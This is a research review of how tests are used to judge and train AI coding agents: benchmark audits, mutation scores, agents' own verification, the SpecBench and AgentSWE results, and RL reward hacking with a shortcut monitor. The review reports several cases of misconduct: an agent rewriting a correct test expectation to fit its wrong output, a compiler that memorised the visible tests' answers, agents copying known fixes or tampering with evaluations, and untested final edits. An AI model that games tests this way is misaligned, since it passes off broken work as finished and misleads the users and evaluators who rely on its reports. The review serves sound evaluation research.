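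Over-strict hidden tests also complicate the results of Ahmed and colleagues, whose tasks came from the same benchmark. Some patches they counted as overfitted may have been right and failed only because of a name or an unstated requirement. Their rates of 21.8% and 33.0% are probably too high as measures of wrong code, though nobody has worked out by how much. METR's check suggests the problem is smaller. Its maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues, a small and non-random sample, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a task can have an over-strict test while the patches that fail it are wrong for other reasons.

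OpenAI's other objection to SWE-bench Verified was that models had seen the answers, since the issues and fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over as many as 15 turns, and each of them reproduced an original fix or exact details of a task. Remembering a fix can also help a model pass tests that demand more than the request specifies. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request didn't spell out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Passing this way overstates the model's ability, but it isn't a false pass, because a remembered fix can still work.

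OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. After AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

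This audit did count weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which OpenAI calls low-coverage tests. The agent-assisted review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers chose them as the most common fault in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests produce fewer failures. Most of the broken tasks had over-strict tests, descriptions that left out something the tests required, or misleading instructions. An independent audit of the full benchmark, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, reported that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

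OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped it after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI named no replacement, but it wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, because the tests that accompany an ordinary fix were meant to check that fix, not every other way of solving the problem.

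## How good the tests are that agents write for themselves

Ahmed and colleagues judged generated tests, one per bug report, by which patches each test accepted. To judge a whole set of tests, researchers instead take a working program, break it on purpose in many small ways, and count how many of the broken versions the tests detect.

### Mutation testing

Suppose an online shop delivers free of charge on orders of 50 or more:

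```python
def free_delivery(total):
    return total >= 50
```

Replacing `>=` with `>` produces a mutant, a copy of the program with one deliberate fault. A customer who spends exactly 50 now pays for delivery. Tests with orders of 20 and 80 pass on both versions, even though they run every line of the function. A test with an order of exactly 50 fails on the mutant, which is called "killing" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a set of tests kills.

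The score is related to *b*, the pass rate of wrong code in the earlier formula. Tests that kill 75% of mutants let 25% of them pass, and *b* would also be 25% if an agent's real mistakes resembled the mutants. They may not, because a mutant usually has one fault in otherwise correct code, while an agent that has misunderstood a request may get several things wrong at once.

### Test suites written from a specification

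*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) applied the method to 165 open-source command-line programs, mostly written in Rust, Go and C or C++. Each agent had to write a complete test suite from a written specification, without seeing the program.

The researchers found the projects' own documentation too thin for this, so they started from the programs' existing large test suites. A coding agent wrote a specification describing every behaviour those reference tests check. The researchers then had agents write programs and tests from the draft, and corrected it wherever it had caused a failure. They stopped when the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests. A typical finished specification is about 5,600 words long.

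To make the mutants, the researchers chose six reference tests for each section of the specification. For each test, an agent altered the program so that it violated one requirement and failed that test. The researchers kept the best three mutants per section and had an agent narrow the fault in each. They dropped any mutant that still passed its intended test, and any that failed more than 20% of the other tests. This left an average of 74 mutants per program, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test.

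A generated test is valid if the correct program passes it. Only valid tests count toward the mutation score, because a test that fails on every program would kill all the mutants. In a separate trial, the same models built each program from its specification, and the reference tests scored the results.

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
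| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

On average, 88% of the tests were valid, so the agents mostly understood what the programs should do, but their tests didn't check enough of it. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify.

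The contrast is real, but the percentages in the first and last columns are not on the same scale. Most mutants fail only one reference test, so even a random half of the reference tests would kill only about half of those mutants. And a program that passes 91.8% of the reference tests still has many faults. On the median reference suite of 679 tests, it would fail about 56.

Unclear specifications don't explain the low scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Suite size mattered more. Compared with the reference suites, Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests, while Opus 5 wrote almost as many.

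Agents also left out combinations of inputs. The program ast-grep searches code for patterns and accepts several files at once, and one mutant of it ignored the second file. Opus 5 had a test with two files, which killed the mutant, but Sol tested the command with only one. Another ast-grep mutant survived both suites. It produced a completion script for the Zsh shell when asked for one for Elvish, a different shell. Opus 5 did request the Elvish script, but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the program's commands.

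More reasoning improves the tests somewhat. Sol's score rose from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at its highest, which cost about five times as much. Pooling tests from different models helps less. The combined tests from Opus 5, Sol and Gemini killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5's tests alone by the same count.

Agents in ordinary use would probably do worse, because few users write specifications as detailed as the benchmark's. On 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the benchmark's specification and 4.0% with the developers' documentation.

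### How wrong code gets past an agent's own checks

The agents in that benchmark wrote tests for a program they had not written, whereas Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied agents that checked their own code as they worked. The benchmark in this second study had 17 tasks from finite element analysis, which engineers use to compute how a structure bends or stretches by dividing it into small pieces. Six models in two scaffolds submitted 926 solutions, of which 249 failed the benchmark's independent checks. For each failed run, language models classified what had gone wrong with the agent's own checks, using categories that the researchers had developed from a sample of the records. A run could fall into several categories.

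Missing coverage was the most common problem, at 73.1%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube lined up with the axes, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3% of the runs, the agent relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, which a wrong program's output can also have.

These two figures are high partly because of how the researchers chose the runs. If an agent's checks pass and its code is wrong, the checks must have missed something. The rarer categories say more about how that happens:

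- **The same error in code and test (28.5%).** Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to work out the expected results. Its tests passed, but four of the five benchmark checks failed.
- **A test changed to fit a wrong result (12.0%).** Kimi K3 had a correct expected value for the stress in a material. When its program disagreed, it replaced that value with a calculation that matched the program's output. This category also includes runs where the agent kept the test but explained the mismatch away.
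- **Edits after the last test (6.0%).** GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new version without running it.
- **Assertions too loose to fail (4.4%).** Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to measure, so a program that reported no movement at all would have passed.

The first of these measures how often an agent puts one misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, as critics say can happen, but only among failed runs in one field. Locking the test file, as Anthropic recommends for bug fixes, would stop an agent from rewriting a correct expectation, but not from explaining away a failure. Scaffolds can also prevent untested edits. Of the 15 runs with such edits, 14 used a scaffold that required the last execution to succeed but did not check that the agent submitted the code it had run.

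The three models that classified the runs agreed on every label in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest. Hamdi and colleagues did not classify successful runs, so the same weak checks may be common in those too.

They also asked 15 models to write tests in a single response. The prompt described what each test should check, and a test succeeded if it accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was best at writing the programs, with 87.1% correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, and 74.3% of its tests succeeded. However, Luna had the lowest mutation score in TestSuiteBench. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for Luna's lower standing in TestSuiteBench is that an agent there has to decide for itself what to test.

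### What a clean check is worth in practice

The value of a pass also depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured both for ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Language models read each transcript and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment, scored the result with the official evaluator, and compared the score with the results of the agent's next checks. A check could be a test, a look at a file or a query to a running service.

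Agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time, and these checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions. A clean result was much less informative than a reported error, since only 51.5% of solutions with a clean result were correct, while 92.7% of those with a reported error were wrong.

The earlier formula explains this. On average, 32% of first solutions were correct (*c*), correct solutions got a clean result 90% of the time (*a*), and wrong ones at most 39% of the time (*b*). Therefore

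P(correct given a clean check) = (0.32 × 0.90) / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39) ≈ 52%.

Better models aren't necessarily better at catching their own mistakes. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong first solutions, while those of the small model Qwen3.5-9B exposed 69.8%, perhaps because the mistakes GPT-5.5 still made were harder to find. But when a check found no problem, the solution was correct 64.2% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 29.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, because GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct about four times as often.

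The agents' work after their first complete solution raised average accuracy from 31.9% to 57.3%. They repaired about half of the errors they detected, ranging from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. The 51.5% figure describes only the first round of checks, so it is not the share of final answers that were correct. It also depends on how well the three judging models read the transcripts. On 20 transcripts that people had reviewed, each model got all of its labels right 77% to 87% of the time.

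### Does writing tests help?

Accuracy could rise after a first solution even if the agent writes no test files, since it can also run existing tests or inspect the output. Chen and colleagues studied the test files agents wrote in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 runs, six models each attempted all 500 issues with a standard prompt, which advised testing edge cases but let the model choose how. The other 2,000 runs were the prompt experiment, in which four of the models attempted the issues again.

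With the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. A model can therefore do well without new test files, but they may still be useful, since the two models differ in many other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most issues, 74.4%, and wrote test files for 83.6%. Comparing solved with unsolved issues doesn't settle whether the files help either, because the issues differ in difficulty. Agents that wrote test files ran them an average of 6.5 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.8 times on issues they solved, probably because harder issues lead to more testing.

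The five models that wrote enough test files to compare used about five statements that print a value for every assertion (44,196 to 8,796). Most of the printed values were function results, intermediate values or fields of objects. This kind of inspection would not raise a mutation score.

The prompt experiment is better evidence about cause and effect because it compares each model with itself on the same issues. Chen and colleagues told two models to write at least one new test file and told two other models not to write any.

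| Model | Instruction | Issues where the model started or stopped writing test files as told | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
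| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved issues is statistically significant. The savings for the two models told to write no tests are large, and Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as much text per issue. But the confidence intervals don't rule out real losses, and the lower end of Kimi's corresponds to 32 fewer solved issues. DeepSeek stopped writing test files on 373 issues. Among these, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed before. This is only weak evidence that its tests had been useful, because these issues were selected by what the agent happened to do in both runs.

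Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, so chance variation also makes the comparison less certain. GPT-5.2's total stayed at 359, but it solved 27 issues it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. The change of prompt may have caused some of these differences, or they may be what a second attempt with the same prompt would produce.

Since the agents could still run the project's own tests, the experiment measured only the value of additional test files in mature projects. Self-written tests might matter more in a new program that has no tests yet.

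### Repairing code against better tests

Chen and colleagues varied whether agents wrote test files, but not how good the files were. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied the quality of the tests and found that quality determines whether the tests help or harm.

Their system divides the work between two agents. The test agent reads the issue and the original code and writes a test, without seeing any attempted fix. The scaffold accepts the test only if it fails on the original code, and then freezes it so the repair agent cannot change it. The repair agent writes a patch and, if the test fails, can revise the patch up to five times. The scaffold submits the first patch that passes. If the test agent produces no acceptable test in five attempts, the scaffold submits the repair agent's first patch.

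In one Django issue, a function had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The repair agent's first patch checked the type only if the argument was not empty, so the function accepted an empty list. The frozen test called the function with an empty list and expected an error. The test failed, and the agent corrected the condition.

Both agents used the model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The table below shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the repair agent solved with tests from different sources, before and after its own training. A valid test fails on the original code and passes on the official fix.

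| Source of the test | Issues with a valid test | Solved, untrained repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained model made the results worse. Unless this was chance, some of those tests must have rejected correct patches and led the agent to break them. Weak tests can't easily explain the loss, because the scaffold submits the first patch unchanged if it passes. Over-strict tests can therefore damage code as well as distort benchmark scores.

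Tao and colleagues first trained the test agent to imitate 5,000 runs by a stronger model. They then rewarded it for valid tests, with a higher reward for tests that also distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. Together, the two trained agents solved 72.6% of the issues, 11.4 percentage points more than the untrained repair agent without tests. Training the repair agent produced most of that gain, raising its score to 68.3% without tests. Adding the trained test agent's tests produced the remaining 4.3 points.

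This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because the intervals for the two models they told not to write test files include a loss of four points. In their runs, the agent could also ignore its own tests, whereas Tao and colleagues' scaffold returned each failure to the repair agent for another attempt.

ExecCritic achieves its gain with extra computation for writing the test and revising the patch, and Tao and colleagues did not compare the system with an agent that uses the same amount of computation in another way. The repair agent trained with official tests on a separate set of issues, and when it trained with generated tests instead, the final score was 70.9%. The test agent trained only on Python, and 66.7% of its tests were valid on Rust issues but 2.4% on Java issues.

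Separate agents can also make the same mistake, since both read the same request. Hamdi and colleagues tried a similar division on their engineering tasks, where a tester had to approve the code before submission. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%. When each model worked alone, giving a single response without running any code, the figures were 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. Because only the pair could run code, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate tester. Across both role assignments, the testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

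A generated test helped much less on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Using its own tests in the same system, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Feedback from the official tests raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 73.4%, so there was room for improvement. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests cover too little. The median issue on SWE-bench Pro has three official tests that the original code fails, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified, but the test agent writes its test for a single behaviour.

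## SpecBench: passing every visible test and failing when features combine

A test of a single behaviour can't detect a fault that appears only when several features work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) introduces a benchmark to expose such faults. Its 30 tasks each ask for a whole program and come from systems programming, which covers software such as databases, compilers and emulators. In the benchmark's reference versions, the smallest program, a JSON parser, takes about 1,500 lines, and the largest, an operating-system kernel, takes about 110,000.

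### Features tested alone and together

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests mostly combine the same features. An average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The specification states that users will combine the features, and the reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

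One task is a database that answers queries in the language SQL. The visible tests check four operations separately: `SELECT` picks columns, `JOIN` matches rows from two tables, `GROUP BY` gathers rows into groups, and `HAVING` filters the groups. A hidden test might combine them as in this invented query, which lists the average salary in every department with more than ten employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, AVG(employees.salary)
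FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

To answer it, the `GROUP BY` code has to find `departments.name`, a column that the `JOIN` brought in. If that code searches only the first table's columns, the query fails, even though `JOIN` and `GROUP BY` each work on their own.

Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between the two sets of tests:

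gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one moves the hidden score by about nine points. The gap means little without the hidden pass rate, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

### Where the gaps were largest

In about 2,000 runs, Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent called OpenCode with several other models. An outer program called each agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code it should work on next. Under the simplest strategy, Linear, the agent always revised its latest version. Autoresearch was similar but kept the version with the best score on the visible tests. AIDE, which some of the same researchers had developed,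 could branch off from an earlier version.

In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the differences between them showed up only in the hidden scores. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had larger gaps, though even the strongest had some. Strategy mattered less, and none was best for every agent. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Codex got its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

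Gaps also grew with the size of the reference program. The researchers fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that one run in ten exceeds. It rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the abstract gives 28), or about 8 points for each doubling. On tasks under 10,000 lines the worst-case gap was 21 points, and on those over 25,000 lines it was 100. But size is only a rough guide to the gap on any one task, since the line accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

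The larger tasks also had fewer visible tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines had one visible test for roughly every 100 lines of reference code, and those over 25,000 lines had one for roughly every 840. The effect of a longer program therefore can't be separated from that of sparser testing in the trend across tasks.

Giving an agent more attempts did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step of the search, taking the average of the middle half of runs as typical. The typical gap never reached zero, and the 90th percentile often grew as the search went on.

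An earlier version of the study found something similar when agents had up to 100 steps to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the small program alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. The researchers count a public gain without a private one as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. But some of these gains may be real speedups in programs that take up too little of the training time to noticeably change the private score.

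### Memorised answers and disconnected features

The most blatant case came from the C compiler task. Codex wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, instead of translating the programs into instructions a computer can run. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which did worse on the visible tests but far better on the hidden ones. AIDE selected the version with stored answers because it scored higher on the visible tests.

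| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler with memorised answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with disconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 |

Zhao and colleagues inspected representative programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A much more common failure was what they call feature isolation, where each feature works alone but the parts share no state. The SQL database, for example, had separate code for each operation and no shared record of the columns, aliases and totals that a query had produced so far. Other programs failed only on edge cases. Weaker models produced fewer programs that worked as intended and more with isolated features.

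### Gaming the tests or failing to integrate

An agent can have a positive reward hacking gap, as Zhao and colleagues call their measure, without having gamed the visible tests. They take any positive value as evidence of gaming, but concede that the SQL agent did not hack deliberately. A weak model that honestly tried to build a complete database, but couldn't get its parts to work together, would also pass the easy single-feature tests and fail the combined ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the same ambiguity in an experiment that trained models on coding problems, where a gap between a lax checker and a strict one can come from honest but buggy code.

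Hidden tests can also require something the specification leaves out, as OpenAI found in its audits of SWE-bench. SpecBench's reference programs prove that a program can pass both sets of tests, but not that someone with only the specification would know everything the hidden tests require.

A gap can also arise without any fitting to the visible tests, as it did with another compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line program under human supervision, using a large collection of C test programs rather than SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Of the 299 hidden tests for this task, 61 check for such errors, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe the visible tests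 as covering individual features such as pointers and functions.

The researchers trace the fault to the test collection that guided the compiler's development, which never checks that a compiler rejects invalid code. This convincingly explains how the fault survived, but it describes a missing kind of test rather than an attempt to cheat.

The trend by model strength also fits the innocent explanation, since weaker models should find it harder to integrate features. Deliberate exploitation may follow the opposite trend. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, compared benchmark scores under a standard and a stricter set-up and concluded that reward hacking was far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scored 91.2% under the standard set-up and 82.0% under the stricter one, although GPT models did not show the same escalation. Cursor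 studied models that could look up known fixes, which is a different shortcut from feature isolation, so both trends may hold.

A third set of tests would help to separate the explanations. It would check the same single features as the visible tests, but with new inputs, such as different tables and values. If *V*, *N* and *H* are the pass rates on the visible, new and hidden tests, then

*V* − *H* = (*V* − *N*) + (*N* − *H*).

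The first difference on the right measures how closely the program fits particular test inputs. The second measures how much its score drops when tests cover combinations and other previously untested behaviour. SpecBench does not include the new tests, but the memorising compiler would fail them, so nearly all of its 97 points would fall under *V* − *N*. The SQL database would probably pass them, so most of its 65 points would fall under *N* − *H*.

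Reading the code can also reveal memorised answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching agents that hard-code test cases or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests brought only minimal improvement. Feature isolation is harder to judge from code, because separate code for each feature may be a shortcut or just poor design. The record of the agent's work would help distinguish the two. An agent that ran a combined query, saw it fail and still declared the task finished ignored a known fault, while one that spent its remaining attempts on repairs was trying to meet the request.

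Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden tests unchanged. On the SQL task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could integrate the features once a failing test revealed the problem. Part of the drop may come from lower scores on the harder visible tests. On the C compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved, as one would expect if the integration was too hard for the agents. Missing feedback and difficulty probably both contribute to the gap, in proportions that vary by task.

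Under either explanation, a program can pass every single-feature test and still fail most of the combinations users would try. The visible pass rate is therefore poor evidence that the whole program works, especially when the program is large. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy, because new inputs expose memorised answers, but a model that can't integrate features needs more help than a failing test provides.

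### Agents that build other agents

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found similar gaps in 25 tasks that resemble work a customer might commission. Each task asks a coding agent to build or improve another agent, meaning a program that uses a language model to do one recurring job, such as translating scientific papers. The coding agent starts from scratch in ten tasks, adds features to an existing product in ten, and tries to raise a working agent's benchmark score in five.

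In the first twenty tasks, the coding agent sees the written requirement and two example cases, and can have its work scored on those examples several times. Six hidden cases then test the final version and also cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. A language model grades each result from 0 to 100 against a rubric based on the requirement.

Wang and colleagues ran five models in Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best average on the hidden cases for new agents, at 19.1, and tied with GPT-5.5 for the best on added features, at 31.6. In 11 runs, the finished new agent scored at least 90 on the examples, but these agents averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases.

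One of the 11, written by the model Qwen3.6, was supposed to analyse databases. It matched the two example requests by their wording and ran queries written for them, without calling a language model. It finished with a score of 96 on the examples but failed all six hidden cases.

Overfitting explains only part of the shortfall. Of 270 recorded runs of new agents on hidden cases, 157 scored zero because they crashed, ran out of time or produced no valid result. Some crashed because they tried to install software in a directory where the requirement forbade it. A language model that graded the source code without running it could not distinguish the agents that scored zero from the rest. The two groups' average code scores, excluding Qwen3.6, were 44.2 and 45.8.

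When DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to existing products, feedback on the examples often identified a requirement that its work violated. In eight of ten runs, the final version still violated that requirement on hidden cases. Nine of the ten runs used every submission, so the model seems to have tried to meet the requirement and failed. Qwen3.6 stopped too soon, typically ending its session just after announcing a plan. It submitted nothing on any of these tasks, so passing tests can't have caused it to stop.

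The five benchmark tasks are easier to compare because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. On average, the final versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote special instructions for the kinds of office task it had seen, and its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks but lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. Chance probably accounts for part of the average difference, because the evaluation kept whichever version had the best visible score, and in 19 of the 25 runs that version solved at most one more case than the runner-up.

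Agents with similarly high visible scores could have very different hidden scores. In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built all ten new agents with more running time for each case. Its document question-answering agent scored 98.8 on the visible examples and 81.2 on the hidden cases, while its theorem-proving agent scored 100 and 16.7.

SpecBench always gave its agents visible tests, so it doesn't show how they would have done without any. Wang and colleagues tried this on two tasks, with three builds for each number of examples:

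| Task | Hidden score with no examples | With two examples | With four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

The first two examples helped a great deal, even though coding agents often overfit to them. The drop on the slides task could be due to chance, because the scores of the three builds with two examples had a standard deviation of 15 points.

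Wang and colleagues also told the coding agent to write additional cases and run the finished program on them. This comparison used all six hidden cases. The average for PDF translation rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the variation between builds, and the average for slides rose from 29.6 to 31.2.

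## What agents learn when passing tests is the training reward

In most of the experiments described so far, a false pass spoiled only one piece of work. When developers reward a model for passing tests during training, a false pass also changes how the model handles later tasks.

### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks built for this kind of training. Its tasks follow the SWE-bench format. The agent edits the code, the training program runs the hidden tests, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The builders of such collections check only that the official fix passes the tests and that the original code fails them. The Django test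 that accepted the Qwen flush patch meets both conditions.

The agent attempts each task several times, and a method called GRPO compares the attempts. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at the task

Suppose three of eight attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.375. Each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text and commands of the passing attempts and less likely to produce those of the failing ones. If one of the three passing patches is wrong, it gets the same +0.625 as the two correct ones. If a test rejects a correct patch because of a function name, training makes the model less likely to write that patch. When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the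 model learns nothing from the task.

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) reports a false pass from the training of an open model. Yang and colleagues trained the model to fix bugs and to write tests that reproduce them. A test earned the reward if it failed on the original code and passed once the official fix was in place. For Django issue 16877, the model received the full reward for a test that met this rule but covered too little of the issue. The rule doesn't measure coverage, so if an issue asked for a new function, a test that only checked whether the function existed would qualify. Late in training, Yang and colleagues also reused recent successes in the current round, so a false pass could count more than once. They describe false passes as occasional.

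A simple model shows when training makes a shortcut more common. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the agent takes the shortcut, *s* the pass rate of those attempts, and *h* the pass rate of honest ones. If training adjusts only this one choice, then

push toward the shortcut ∝ *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *h*).

Training makes the shortcut more common only if it passes more often than honest work does. This effect is weak while the shortcut is rare. With the same pass rates, it is about five times as strong when the agent takes the shortcut in half of its attempts as when it does so in 5%, so a shortcut can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The effect is also stronger on hard tasks, where the pass rate for honest work, *h*, is low. But a wrong patch that can pass a weak test may pass no more often than a correct one. In that case the shortcut's pass rate, *s*, is about equal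 to *h*, and training doesn't make either approach more common.

### Penalising shortcuts during training

*The Verification Horizon* argues that training widens the gap between tests and the user intent they approximate. Training rewards any solution that passes the tests, and a stronger model finds more ways to pass without doing what the user intended. The paper says a good reward must be practical to compute at scale, faithful to the user's intent, and hard to exploit as the model improves. Unit tests fall short mainly on faithfulness to intent.

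The paper treats reward hacking as a kind of false pass in which the agent actively exploits something, such as leaked information. In the review that flagged overfitting to visible tests, the agent ran on the Qwen Team's own model, Qwen-Turbo, and retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs. Those runs passed 72.3% of the time, above the 60.0% average. Runs in which the agent tampered with the evaluation passed only 41.5% of the time.

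According to the simple model, training should encourage the first behaviour and discourage the second. However, these pass rates come from attempts at different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. An agent that tampers only when stuck would have a low pass rate even if tampering helped.

The researchers then trained another version of Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor. The monitor checked the record of each attempt for signs that the agent had obtained the answer instead of working it out, and reduced the reward when it found one. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and recurring ones went onto the list of things the monitor checked for.

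The table compares results on three benchmarks, as percentages of attempts. An attempt that passed the tests counts as a hacked pass if the monitor found a shortcut and as a clean pass if it found none. The last column is the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.49 | 41.35 | 77.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 64.98 | 0.70 | 65.68 |
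| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.73 | 23.76 | 74.49 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.33 | 0.84 | 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.43 | 20.61 | 54.04 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.27 | 0.13 | 50.40 |
| Average | No | 40.22 | 28.57 | 68.79 |
| Average | Yes | 60.53 | 0.56 | 61.09 |

On average, hacked passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary test score, which counts both, fell by almost eight points, so ranking the two models by that score alone would put the one that took more shortcuts first.

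The 20-point rise in clean passes overstates the gain in skill. An agent that looked up a fix might have solved the issue without it, but the clean score counts that attempt as a failure. The same monitor set the penalties and labelled the results, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from its list would count as clean.

A hacked pass can still give the user working code, because a copied fix can be correct. The experiment measured how the agents passed the tests, so some of the patches it counted as clean may still be wrong.

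### Adding tests that catch false passes

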